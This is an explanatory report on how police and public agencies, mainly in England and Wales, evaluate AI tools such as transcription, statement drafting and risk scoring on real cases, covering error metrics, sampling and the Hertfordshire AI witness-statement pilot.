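# Testing AI tools on real cases before police and public agencies scale them, and the accountable human in the loop

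## Which AI tools are police and public agencies adopting, and what does it mean to test them on real cases?

Police forces and other public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to write up interviews, search evidence, recognise faces and estimate how likely a person is to commit a crime or fall victim to one. Nearly all of these tools learn patterns from past data and return a probable answer, so some of their answers are wrong. A wrong answer can lead officers to pursue the wrong suspect, or make a weak case look strong enough to charge. Testing a tool on real cases means running it on material from closed or live cases, rather than invented or cleaned-up examples, to find out how often it errs before many people depend on it.

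Much of the recent record comes from England and Wales, where the 43 territorial police forces have mostly chosen and paid for their own AI. Each chief officer decides when and how their force uses it, according to the Home Office (interior ministry) factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). Two forces may therefore test the same product separately, and a third may buy it without the means to test it.

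### Four kinds of tool

Some tools draft or summarise text using large language models, which generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. In the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, the most ambitious products turn body-worn camera recordings into draft police reports, which officers then inspect, edit and sign. Probation officers in England and Wales, who supervise offenders in the community, have a similar aid called Justice Transcribe. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), it summarised more than 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and June 2026 and reportedly halved the time staff spent on notes. The paper also cautions that staff who must check every output carefully may end up with more work, and that a tool can shift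 work to other staff.

Other tools search evidence. *England and Wales*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports that West Midlands Police use BriefCam software to make recorded video searchable. The probation service's case management system, nDelius, now lets staff search case notes by meaning, even when the officer who wrote the note used different words or misspelled them. In its launch statement for a new national AI centre, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026), the government credited AI with reviewing 800 hours of footage in a kidnapping case in three hours, which produced an early guilty plea. That figure measures speed, but the government published no accompanying count of relevant footage that the tool missed.

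A third group of tools identifies people, and facial recognition is a familiar example. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. After a crime, officers can also take a still from a security camera and search a photo database for the same face.

The remaining tools score risk. West Yorkshire Police use Corvus IOM Case to score how likely a person is to reoffend. Lincolnshire Police run CESIUM on the force's own systems to flag children at risk of exploitation. Risk scoring is much older than modern AI. Since 2002, the probation service has used the Offender Assessment System, which applies fixed statistical weights to facts about a person, without machine learning. It still needs retesting because the weights become less accurate as offending patterns change.

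Some products fit more than one of these groups, and agencies can also use several tools in sequence. An interview recording may pass through a transcription tool, then a translation tool, then a summariser, with each later step building on any mistake in the transcript. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 policing tasks that language models could take on and 17 risks, with more than 40 examples of how those risks could affect a case as it moves through the system.

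### How many tools are in use

Until recently, nobody had a single list of the AI tools in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. Researchers at Northumbria University and five partner universities compiled one as part of a four-year project called PROBabLE Futures. *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gathered public information from police bodies, government, vendors and universities, then interviewed people who knew the tools to check entries and find missing ones. By the interim report of December 2025, the team had interviewed nine police officers from seven forces, two lawyers, two people from industry and three from regulators or oversight bodies. It counted only tools that use machine learning, and recorded who had built each one, who used it, its stage of deployment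 and where it fitted in the justice process.

The interim count was 58 tools. *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the interviews, published in June 2026, counts 70. Northumbria University says that 27 of these are in live use, around 34 are at trial or pilot stage, and commercial vendors supply 52% of the total. Statewatch, working from the same map, also counts 27 live tools but only 27 in trials, and lists the rest as experimental or of unknown status. The university probably counted some of the experimental tools as pilots. Both tallies are best read as minimums, because some forces ignored or refused interview requests, and the map could easily miss a tool that no force or vendor has mentioned in public.

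In the interim data, 43 of the 58 tools had a use in investigation and 44 in community policing and the management of known offenders (one tool can count at several stages). Only two had a use in the decision to charge, one in the trial, and none in sentencing. Taka and colleagues suggest that agencies may be more cautious close to the decisions that matter most. But tools used earlier can still affect those decisions, because a summary that AI writes during an investigation travels with the case file to the prosecutor and can reach the probation officer who advises the court on a sentence.

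The same researchers found little evaluation of the generative tools, which produce new text or images. They named one exception, a trial of AI-drafted witness statements at Hertfordshire Constabulary. A team member told Statewatch that 40% of the mapped tools used generative AI for at least one task by mid-2026.

### PoliceAI

The government launched PoliceAI, the National Centre for AI in Policing, on 10 June 2026 in response to this patchwork. The centre grew out of the AI team at the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), through which chief officers coordinate their work. The College of Policing, the professional body that sets standards and guidance for forces, hosts the centre until a planned National Police Service can take it over. The NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026) puts the centre's staff at about 50.

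PoliceAI's AI Lab will develop and adapt tools, compare commercial and open-source models on British police material, and run a "sandbox", a closed environment where forces can try a model on data before using it in daily work. A second team will help forces buy and adopt what the Lab has tested, including by funding set-up and training. The early priorities are tools that prepare case files, help officers find material they must disclose to the defence, analyse video quickly, and sort child abuse images. PoliceAI will not host models for everyday use or rule on whether it is ethical for a force to use one, and chief officers will keep responsibility for those choices. The government has also promised independent tests for accuracy and bias, and a public register of the tools in use, with a first version due in autumn 2026.

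Published figures for PoliceAI's funding differ. The NPCC's *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026), a January press release, announced a "£115m centre", while the statements at the June launch give £75 million over three years. According to the Home Office factsheet, the £115 million is for all police AI and automation. It includes the £75 million for PoliceAI and also pays for 40 more live facial recognition units, software that redacts video, call-handling tools and the automation of routine data entry. A further £26 million for a national facial recognition system brings the package to £141 million, which the launch statement rounds to £140 million.

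The timetable deserves more attention than the budget because the government announced a national rollout before the pilots had produced any results. PoliceAI is to run large pilots of tools that triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence in up to ten forces during 2026–27, and the government has said that all forces will get these tools in 2027. Forces can still learn from the pilots, mostly about how to install and use the tools, but it is harder to see how the pilots could lead to a decision not to proceed.

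### From the laboratory to national use

A tool can pass through five stages between a vendor's demonstration and general use, and at each one more depends on its output.

| Stage | What the tool works on | Who sees or uses the output |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Invented, cleaned-up or standard test material | Testers |
| Closed-case test | Finished cases, which testers can compare with the human record | Testers |
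| Shadow test | Live cases, in parallel with normal work | Testers, but not the people deciding the case |
| Limited live pilot | Live cases | A small group of staff, under extra checks and with rules for stopping |
| Scaling | Live cases across a whole organisation, or many | All staff who have access |

The middle three are real-case tests. Agencies cannot skip from the laboratory to general use because tidy material hides the errors that matter. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a November 2025 workshop on how to evaluate language models for policing, held by PROBabLE Futures, the NPCC and the Home Office. One participant said that regional accents, shouting, whispering, several people talking at once, background noise and broken grammar all degrade a transcription tool in practice. An interview with a frightened victim may contain most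 of these problems, none of which appear in a clean studio recording. Participants also wanted live testing to begin with simple, less personal crimes such as shoplifting and to reach sexual offences only later.

Official guidance uses slightly different words for the stages. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) asks every force to test a machine-learning tool on the force's own data, however much testing the vendor has already done. It calls the first round "alpha" testing. In the next round, "beta" testing, a limited number of officers may try the tool on live data, but the output must not affect any member of the public. A beta test therefore falls between a shadow test and a limited live pilot. The College also tells forces to lock the tool before each live round, since the results would no longer describe a model that changed during the test.

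### How testers describe errors

Precision and recall are the most important measures for any tool that flags things, whether faces, documents or people at risk. Precision is the share of the tool's flags that are correct. Recall is the share of the items it should have flagged that it did flag. The College of Policing's *Appendix 1* illustrates both with a tool that predicts which postcodes burglars will target. Suppose an area has 1,000 postcodes and burglars strike 60 of them. The tool flags 50 postcodes, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and its recall is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

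A vendor could describe the same tool as 95% accurate, because it was right about 950 of the 1,000 postcodes, including 920 quiet ones that it did not flag. A tool that never flagged anything would be 94% accurate. This is why the College tells forces not to rely on accuracy when they test such tools, especially for rare events.

Most such tools produce a score and report a match or raise a flag only when the score is above a set threshold. A higher threshold usually means fewer false alarms and more misses, so where to set it depends on which mistake does more harm. A force can tolerate sending a few crime-prevention leaflets to the wrong postcode, but it can tolerate very few misses when a missed warning may lead to a death. For face searches, the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a candidate anyway. At a rate of 1%, ten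 in a thousand such searches would show an officer an innocent person's face.

All of these figures depend on ground truth, the answer that testers treat as correct when they score the output. For burglaries, testers can use crime records, which are imperfect because some victims never report the crime. A summary of a case file has no single correct version, and two good detectives might write quite different ones. Participants at the November workshop agreed that the work of human experts should be the benchmark, but that leaves open how far a tool's output can differ from theirs and still be acceptable.

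Generative tools can also hallucinate, which means they present made-up content as fact. Evdoxia Taka, one of the mapping researchers, told Statewatch that a tool might inadvertently add material to a witness statement and make a weak case look stronger, so that a suspect is charged when the police should have dropped the case. An omission can do as much damage, and a reader who has only the summary cannot notice it.

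Agencies usually answer such worries by pointing to the human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the output before it takes effect. But reviewers can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces without enough checking. The Northumbria team concluded that the human in the loop often exists in name only. It also noted that people may check less as a tool gets better, which makes them more likely to miss a very good tool's rare mistakes. One workshop participant asked, "Which human?" A reviewer may be a junior officer with forty drafts to approve and no authority to send one back. An accountable human is a named person who must answer for the decision and has the power to reject the AI output behind it.

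### Two claims

Critics of the current rollout demand that someone independent test a tool on real cases before an agency scales it, and that a named person remain accountable for every decision that AI assists. The human rights group Liberty asks for both in *Demand Limits on Police AI*. The law reform charity JUSTICE, in *AI in policing*, wants an independent body to set standards in statutory codes of practice, much as the Forensic Science Regulator does for forensic science. Ministers and police leaders accept much of both of Liberty's demands in principle. They disagree with the critics mainly over who counts as independent, what a test must show before a rollout, and whether a person who signs off a machine's work can be expected to catch its mistakes. On 25 November 2026, *New inquiry* (2026), from Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, opened an investigation into whether new police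 technologies deliver the benefits their backers intended.

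## How is a tool tested on real cases, step by step?

Before anyone runs the software on real cases, the testers define its job, decide which errors would do harm and set the results it must reach. They then lock the software, compare its work on closed cases with that of experienced staff, and move to live cases only if it passes. The College of Policing describes many of these steps in its guidance on validation and verification. Ogbonna and colleagues add others in their twenty recommendations from the November 2025 workshop. Neither document gives the whole sequence, and they differ on some points, such as how to score text.

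### Defining the task and the harm

"Summarising evidence" is too broad a task to test, because a tool may summarise a shoplifting file well and a riot file badly. Workshop participants worked on four narrower tasks and tried a language-model system on each. The table below pairs those tasks with hypothetical errors to show how much the harm from an error can vary within a single task.

| Task | A serious error | A minor error |
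|---|---|---|
| Translate and transcribe foreign-language audio from a suspect's phone | A threat becomes a joke | Clumsy word order |
| Transcribe a recorded interview with a vulnerable victim | "I did" becomes "I didn't" | A missing "um" |
| Summarise body-worn video of a public order incident | The wrong person throws the punch | A time is a few seconds out |
| Answer questions about a case for an officer who is taking it over | An alibi witness disappears | The same detail appears twice |

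Testers can draw up a similar list for their own tool with help from prosecutors and defence lawyers, who know which details decide cases. An invented detail can make a weak case look strong, but Calder and colleagues point out that it can also make a strong case fail if the defence finds it and uses it to discredit the witness. An edit that seems only to tidy a statement can also do damage, for example if a language model's safety filters remove a swear word when the exact words are part of what the prosecution has to prove.

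The harm also depends on what would happen without the tool. Suppose a video search for a person on a bicycle misses some relevant frames. Calder and colleagues argue that this may matter little if the force has too much footage for anyone to search in time without the tool. It matters more if officers used to watch the footage themselves and have stopped.

### Measuring a tool that flags things

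For a tool that flags items, testers need its recall and its false positive rate, the share of irrelevant items that it flags. In an invented case, a suspect's phone holds 10,000 messages, and 100 of them matter. The tool finds 90% of the messages that matter and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Messages that matter | Messages that do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
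| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, so precision is about 15%. Accuracy is about 95%, because the tool is right about 9,495 of the 10,000 messages. A tool that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. An officer might still welcome the first tool, because it cuts the reading from 10,000 messages to 585. Whether the force can accept it depends mostly on the ten messages it missed, since one of them might clear the suspect.

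Precision also depends on the share of relevant items in the test. With 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant messages, the same tool would have produced 90 correct flags and five false ones, a precision of about 95%. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the buyer knows how common relevant items were in the vendor's test. When relevant items are rare, testers often have to add more of them to their own sample, and they then have to recalculate precision for the normal share.

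The College of Policing also gives a formula that combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1. This tool would score 0.26. The formula weights precision and recall equally, which is hard to justify when a false flag wastes a minute of an officer's time and a miss could deny a suspect a fair trial.

### Why the usual scores for text mislead

Developers of transcription tools usually report a word error rate. To calculate it, a tester lines up the tool's transcript with a human-made reference transcript, counts the words the tool changed, dropped or added, and divides the total by the number of words in the reference. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, use the sentence "I was at home" to show that this rate doesn't reflect how much an error changes the meaning. A tool might write "I was home", "He was at home" or "I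 was not at home". Each version has one error against four reference words and scores 25%, although the last one removes the speaker's alibi.

The same researchers ran an open-source speech recogniser on five-minute recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. Each extract had one speaker in a quiet room, but errors still made up about 10% of the transcripts. Of these errors, 59% were substitutions, in which the software replaced the speaker's words with something else. Of the substitutions, 88.5% changed the meaning, though not always in a way that would matter. The most worrying group was the 26.5% that changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded much like the original, such as "I didn't look at that" for "I did look at that". By the paper's totals, there were roughly three such errors per minute of speech. The study covered one system and only young men, so police should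 not apply its error rate to their own interviews, but it does show that a single error rate can hide how many errors change the meaning.

Scores for summaries and translations have a similar weakness. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference version, while BERTScore uses a language model to estimate whether the two texts mean the same thing. A summary that swaps the names of the attacker and the victim could score well on all three. The College of Policing lists BLEU and ROUGE among the common automated measures, but says people should also review the output. Ogbonna and colleagues are more sceptical of the scores and recommend that experts also inspect the errors and judge how serious they are.

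Evidence from medicine supports the sceptics. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) gave two clinicians 298 pairs of transcripts, each pairing what a patient said with what a speech recogniser wrote. The clinicians judged whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, and graded it 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact or 2 for one with significant impact. Word error rate, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore all tracked these grades poorly.

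When a meeting has several speakers, a tool can also record the right words but attribute them to the wrong person. That may be harmless in a live caption, since the viewer can often see who is talking, but in a police interview it could turn an officer's suggestion into a suspect's admission. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) compares ways of counting such mistakes and concludes that no single measure is ideal.

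### Weighting errors by harm

Ogbonna and colleagues recommend that evaluators weight errors by harm, so that those with serious consequences for an investigation or a trial get the closest scrutiny. The brief proposes no weights, but other fields offer models. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) reports that reviewers in translation research mark each faulty phrase, record the type of error and weight it by severity, and it applies the same idea to scanned text. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of AI voice systems, gives a weight of 10 to errors that endanger life, 5 to fraud or financial loss, 4 to failures towards vulnerable customers, 2 to breaches of privacy and 1 to poor service.

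A police version of the three-point medical scale would need only a small change, to ask whether an uncorrected error would change a reader's view of what happened, who did it or how strong the evidence is. Experts will sometimes disagree. The two clinicians gave the same grade only 79% of the time before they met to settle their differences, and most of the disputes were over whether an error had a minimal effect or none. Testers should have at least two people grade each error independently and report how often the graders agreed.

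The weights given to different errors can decide which tool wins. Suppose tool A makes 40 minor errors and invents one confession, while tool B makes 60 minor errors and invents nothing. If a minor error counts as 1 and an invented confession as 10, tool A wins with the lower score, 50 against 60. If an invented confession counts as 100, tool A scores 140 and loses. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of AI that answers questions about medical images, scored the same results with equal, moderate and steep weights. The ranking of methods hardly changed, but on one dataset the steep weights roughly halved the share of the work that the AI could do within the permitted error rate.

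Testers can fix the weights before the test so that no one can choose them to suit the results. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) describes a score for a farming voice service in which an AI model other than the one under test assigns each word its weight once. A transcript could still score well and fail a separate check of its meaning. For the most serious errors in police transcripts, such as an invented confession or a missing alibi, a separate limit is safer than any weight, because spelling other words correctly, such as street names, should not offset such an error.

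### Setting the pass marks

The success criteria also have to be set before anyone sees the results. The College of Policing's *Embed* (2025), part of its official guidance on data-driven technology, says a force should set clear criteria and should not extend a tool that fails them without more development and another trial. The tool must be robust, accurate and effective, and must either beat the existing method or give the force a new capability. To show that the tool beats the existing method, the force has to measure both.

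A written plan keeps evaluators from passing a disappointing tool by choosing whichever measure makes it look good. The plan should name the main measure, the number of cases, the errors that count as serious and the grounds for leaving a case out. Someone outside the project should hold a dated copy. Ogbonna and colleagues also want police forces to agree on what is "good enough" while they are designing or buying the system, when they can still easily abandon it.

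### Locking the version

Next, the testers lock the tool. For a language model, they should record the model version, the settings, the developer's standing instructions and any document library the tool searches, not just the product's name. Calder and colleagues warn that without these records nobody may be able to repeat or confirm a result later, and that the supplier may already have withdrawn that version. A court could then hear evidence from a tool that no expert can examine. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the contract should forbid unannounced updates during the test.

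The team can keep improving a separate copy, as the College of Policing allows, but each new version needs its own test. Meanwhile, security specialists should attack the locked version to find out whether an intruder could extract case material from it or change its output.

### Choosing the cases, and how many

Someone other than the vendor should draw the closed cases at random from all those the tool might have handled. A project team that picks its own examples will tend to remember the straightforward ones. Random sampling can still miss rare but difficult cases, so testers should add a separate batch of these, such as interviews through an interpreter, with a child, or with a witness who keeps changing the subject. Ogbonna and colleagues advise forces to look for such cases in their own operational experience. Results for the random and the difficult cases should be reported separately,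 because a combined average would not show how well the tool handles either group.

The number of cases limits what a clean result can prove. Suppose a tool drafts statements for 300 closed cases and the experts find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 cases, so the test rules out only higher error rates with 95% confidence. A force that used this tool to draft 50,000 statements a year could still produce up to about 500 with a serious error.

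To lower the upper limit to one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 cases with no serious errors. After a demonstration on 30 such cases, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. If the experts find even one serious error in the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. The cases also have to be independent. Testers would learn much less from 300 statements taken by the same few officers in a single large investigation than from 300 taken across the force.

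Another risk with old cases is that some may be in the model's training data. The model may have trained on news reports and published judgments from a notorious trial, or the supplier may have tuned it on an earlier customer's files. Calder and colleagues warn that test material can leak into training this way, which would inflate the score. The College of Policing requires testers to use data that the tool has not trained on, but a force that buys a commercial language model can seldom check this. The force can ask the supplier for a written account of the training data, and draw part of the sample from cases that began after the model's training ended.

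If the tool does much worse on the recent cases, leakage is a likely explanation. But the comparison is fair only if the recent and older cases are similar. A case that opened and closed within the past few months is probably simple, with an early guilty plea or a quick decision to drop it, and a batch of easy cases could hide the drop in performance.

Police records also leave out unreported crime, as the College acknowledges in *Evolve* (2025), another part of its guidance. StopWatch, which campaigns for fair and accountable policing, objects that the College offers no remedy for this gap. The objection is strongest for tools that predict crime. A transcription tool handles only the interviews that police conduct, so a good sample of those interviews is enough to test it, even if the sample leaves out victims who never came forward.

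### Personal data and consent

Real case files often record traumatic events, and most of the people involved never agreed to have their files used to test software. In the United Kingdom, the Data Protection Act 2018 requires that using the files this way be lawful, fair, necessary and proportionate. Consent is one possible legal basis, but it is valid only if it is free, specific, informed, unambiguous and easy to withdraw.

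Someone who has just reported a rape may be in no state to give that kind of consent. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists questions that a force would have to answer if it used AI to transcribe victims' calls or interviews: whether victims know that the tool makes mistakes, whether a lawyer could cross-examine them on the transcript, and what happens if they change their minds. If the most distressed people withdraw, the remaining sample will be easier than the real work and the tool will look better than it is.

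For these reasons, Ogbonna and colleagues suggest that forces and their lawyers consider another legal basis, that the processing is necessary for policing. They add that a force relying on it should still tell the public, and the people whose data it uses, what it is doing. In a live test, this could mean a spoken explanation at first contact as well as a notice online. For closed cases, relying on necessity may be more humane and more practical, because tracing every victim to ask permission could cause distress.

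A force has the strongest claim of necessity when it has kept the intrusion small. Testers can work inside the force's own systems, remove names where the task allows it, limit who sees the files and delete the outputs on a set date. The supplier's staff usually don't need to see the files. The College expects a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the data, before a project proceeds.

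### Could synthetic cases do the job instead?

Synthetic cases, which people or software invent, avoid most of the privacy problem. Testers who write the script also know the right answer. A force can share these cases with other forces, publish them, and produce as many rare ones as it likes. For example, it could record actors reading the same account of a burglary in ten accents to measure the effect of accent alone.

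The weakness of invented cases is that the people who invent them also decide how messy they will be. Cases written by a language model may be especially easy for another language model to summarise, since both tend to produce orderly, predictable prose. An actor playing a frightened witness can shout, but will rarely mumble, backtrack and contradict themselves as a real one does.

It makes sense to test a tool first on synthetic cases, for early checks, security tests and rare situations, and then on real cases for what can't be tested otherwise. This order also fits the law, because a force can hardly call its use of real files necessary if synthetic ones would have been enough. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend testing a tool on both kinds and comparing the results. If the scores are close, later versions may need testing on fewer real files. If the tool does far better on the synthetic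 cases, the force knows not to rely on those cases.

### Establishing the right answer

The original police record is an unreliable standard for judging a tool's output. An officer may have misheard a name, left out something that seemed unimportant or tidied up a witness's words. If the tool gets the name right and the record has it wrong, a tester who trusts the record will count the correct answer as an error. Testers should build a new reference from the recording, the video or the full set of messages wherever these survive.

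Making reference transcripts takes longer than it sounds. Harrington and colleagues made theirs by correcting the software's output, and all three researchers reviewed each transcript in turn. Despite their training in phonetics, they missed several errors in the early rounds, because reading a wrong word while listening makes it easier to hear that word. It is safer for someone to transcribe from scratch, without seeing the tool's version, and for a second person to check the result. For long interviews, a force might transcribe only selected passages this way, provided it chooses them before running the tool.

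Some passages have no correct transcription because nobody can make out the speech. The Bradford and Leicester recordings had 69 such passages. The software supplied words for 57 of them and left out the other 12 without marking a gap. The reference transcript should label these passages as unintelligible, and testers should count any confident wording there as an error, because a plausible guess may be the most dangerous part of a transcript.

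A case file has no single correct summary, so before seeing the tool's version, two experienced investigators can read the full file and list the facts that any adequate summary must contain. Testers can then count how many of those facts the tool's summary omits and how many of its statements the file does not support. The list will reflect some personal judgement, but it is much easier to debate than a general impression of quality.

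### Comparing the tool with staff

A force needs to know how well its own staff perform a task before it can interpret a tool's error rate. The College of Policing tells forces to judge a generative tool against a person who routinely does the same task, not against perfection. Staff who know they are being tested may take more care than they would at the end of a night shift. If the original statement or summary is still on file, testers can include it as a third version to show what the force produces under ordinary pressure.

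In the College's example, the tool and a member of staff each turn the same interview transcript into a witness statement. A subject expert then sees the versions in random order, without labels, and picks the better one. If the versions were labelled, an expert who championed the project or who distrusts AI might judge them by their source. Testers should put all versions into the same layout and ask the experts afterwards to guess which came from the machine. If most of them guess correctly, the test did not hide the source well enough.

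The College's method has two gaps. First, an expert may prefer a smooth statement that contains an invented detail, because language models are best at writing fluently. The experts should check every version against the source and grade its errors before saying which they prefer. Second, the example starts from a finished transcript, so it cannot catch transcription mistakes. A force that plans to use software for both transcribing the audio and writing the statement should begin the test with the audio.

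Experts can also help decide which qualities are worth scoring. In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) wrote 75 questions and reference answers from Korean police manuals and collected 225 answers from three commercial language models. Police experts and an AI judge rated the answers on 15 criteria and on overall quality. Only five criteria, including factuality, completeness and logical correctness, both predicted overall quality and agreed well enough with the experts' judgements. Explanation quality was not among them because it did not match the experts' ratings closely enough. The models are now old, but the method would work with newer ones.

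Using another AI model to grade outputs can save expensive expert time. Ellis and colleagues trained one to copy their clinicians' grades, with heavy penalties for missing a dangerous error. It reached 90% accuracy, but the final test used only 50 held-out examples, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. An AI judge of that quality could sort thousands of outputs for human attention, but a person should still read any statement that may go to court.

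### Repeating runs and comparing groups

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so one good result may be luck. The College advises forces to run a generative tool several times on the same text. If a tool drafts each of 300 statements five times, testers should report how many cases had a serious error in any of the five drafts, as well as the average, because an officer will see only one draft and cannot know whether it is a bad one. Testers should still count the 1,500 drafts as 300 cases when they calculate the upper limit on the error rate, because drafts of the same interview are not independent.

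Speech recognition can be inconsistent even within a small set of recordings. Harrington and colleagues found that the software transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16, and on other occasions wrote "Baffin", "Brazil" or "profile". A tester who checked the word once would probably have concluded that the software transcribed it reliably. A chatbot's summary may also change with the wording of the request, so where officers write their own requests, several of them should do so in the test.

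A tool can pass overall and still fail for one group of people. Testers therefore split the data by group and compare the results, which the College calls a bias audit. They choose the groups by considering the tool's training data as well as the usual categories of race, sex and age. For example, a tool trained on domestic abuse files may work badly for male victims or female perpetrators because the files contain few of them. Accent and first language may matter most for speech tools, but police files do not always record them, so testers may have to label the recordings themselves.

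Sample size is also a problem when testers look at small groups. If only 15 of the 300 cases without a serious error involved an interpreter, the serious error rate in such cases could still be nearly one in five. The testers should then add more interpreter cases or advise the force not to use the tool in them. Readers of a summary report can distinguish "no evidence of bias" from "too few cases to tell" only if it gives the numbers for each group.

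### From the shadow test to a live pilot

A tool that passes on closed cases can move on to a shadow test, which shows how well it handles the current mix of work, including incomplete files and recordings that start late. Because this material is new, the model cannot have been trained on it, as it might have been on closed cases.

Before a test starts, the team must agree who may break its secrecy, and how, if the tool flags an urgent danger that officers have missed, such as a child at risk. The team must also agree with prosecutors what should happen to the tool's outputs. A shadow transcript is a second version of a witness's account, and the defence may be entitled to know about it. Calder and colleagues report no consensus yet on how to treat such intermediate material. They also report that Hertfordshire Constabulary's trial of AI-drafted statements created extra work because officers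 had to disclose every version.

In a limited live pilot, the tool's output can now affect a member of the public. The College's rules forbid such effects during beta testing, so a force should treat the pilot as a first deployment and obtain the approvals a deployment needs. These include scrutiny of the results by the force's ethics body and signatures from its head of information security and chief constable. A small group of trained staff then uses the tool and checks each output against the source, and the team logs the tool's version, the request, the draft and every correction.

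At least one project has reversed the workshop's advice to begin live testing with shoplifting and leave sexual offences until later. ACE, a Home Office unit that tries out new technology, describes a tool called Prometheus that police were piloting on child sexual abuse cases, with the aim of extending it to many other crimes. Faster work on these cases may protect a child sooner, which is a serious reason to start with them, but an early mistake may also do the most damage there. Starting with them is therefore justified only if the tool has had strong results on closed cases and in a shadow test.

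Good results on shoplifting cases are little evidence that a tool will work on sexual offences, where interviews are longer, witnesses are often more distressed and the exact words matter more. Each move to a more sensitive crime therefore needs its own closed-case results, shadow test and decision. Starting with shoplifting still limits the harm while staff learn to use the tool.

The team should write rules for stopping the pilot before it begins. For example, the pilot might stop if a single invented fact reaches a prosecutor, or if corrections stay above an agreed level for two weeks. Someone who does not depend on the project's success should have the authority to apply these rules. The team should interpret time savings carefully, because Ogbonna and colleagues warn that faster work may mean officers have stopped checking. The team should also test the reviewers by measuring how many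 of the tool's errors they catch.

A pilot of this size can expose faults, but it will seldom show whether the tool leads to better investigations or fairer outcomes. To find that out, a force would need a larger comparison, ideally a randomised trial. The tool will also need retesting, because the College requires a fresh review and verification after any upgrade, and suppliers now release new models every few months. A force that has kept its closed cases, reference answers and scoring rules can repeat the main checks quickly. It should keep some of those cases secret from the supplier, or the next version may do well only because its developers have seen the test.

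## What happened when AI-drafted statements and police reports were tested?

The few independent tests published so far found no reliable saving in officers' time. They also found invented or altered details in the drafts, but no test was large enough to show how often these occur in practice. Most of the evidence comes from an evaluation of AI-drafted witness statements at Hertfordshire Constabulary and a randomised trial of AI-drafted police reports in New Hampshire. Both used software from 2024 or earlier, and language models have improved a great deal since.

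### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire police handle some less urgent domestic abuse calls by video. An officer interviews the victim, writes a witness statement and asks the victim to sign it electronically. The force wanted the Anathem Digital Assistant (ADA) to do most of the writing. After the interview, ADA transcribes the audio and takes two or three minutes to draft a statement, a handover summary and a risk assessment form. The officer then corrects the statement, and the victim still has to agree to it.

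In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) assessed the first version of ADA for the Open University. The force had paused the project during their evaluation, from December 2024 to March 2025, so they used existing material. They interviewed three officers who had used the tool, as well as senior officers, technical staff and a representative of the developer. They also compared 14 AI statements with eight human ones, most of them from test transcripts. For each of four closed cases, the tool produced a new statement to compare with the one officers had originally written without AI. None of the statements came from a live prosecution.

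However, officers used ADA on calls with real victims before the independent comparison with closed cases, so the comparison came too late to protect the first victims from the tool's mistakes.

The researchers scored the statements with Microsoft Editor, the writing checker in Word. All the differences below were statistically significant.

| Average per statement | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 3.86 | 8.75 |
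| Wordy phrases | 1.24 | 3.75 |
| Words per sentence | 18.7 | 26.8 |
| Characters per word | 4.62 | 4.10 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.1 | 63.1 |

The reading ease score depends on sentence and word length, and plain English scores between 60 and 70. ADA wrote shorter sentences than the officers but used longer words, which made its statements harder to read. A second program, which classifies writing styles, labelled the AI statements "academic prose" six times as often as the human ones. It also found that the AI statements gave less context. One officer found the word "insidious" in a statement and knew that the victim had never used it. A jury might doubt a statement that doesn't sound like the witness.

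Neither program checks whether a statement is true. The users' error log is more useful for that, because it lists details that ADA invented. One draft had the witness describe clear weather and an unobstructed view of two people outside an aunt's house, none of which had come up in the interview. Courts consider such details when deciding how far to trust an eyewitness, so this invention would have made the witness look more reliable. Another draft gave a man "a known history of violence", and a third added the time of a threat.

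The developers fixed many early faults quickly, but some of the fixes caused new ones. Hallucinations became rarer as the work went on. Officers still found that ADA left out evidence they needed to prove an offence, especially in complicated cases. They also found that it included people unconnected to the offence, such as a victim's new partner.

### Two accounts of a phone call

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird print parts of an AI statement and an officer's statement from the same interview, with the man's name changed to John. Both describe a Saturday when John took tablets and the victim rang 999. In the officer's version, "he knocked the phone out of my hand", while in ADA's, John "took the phone from my hand and disconnected the call".

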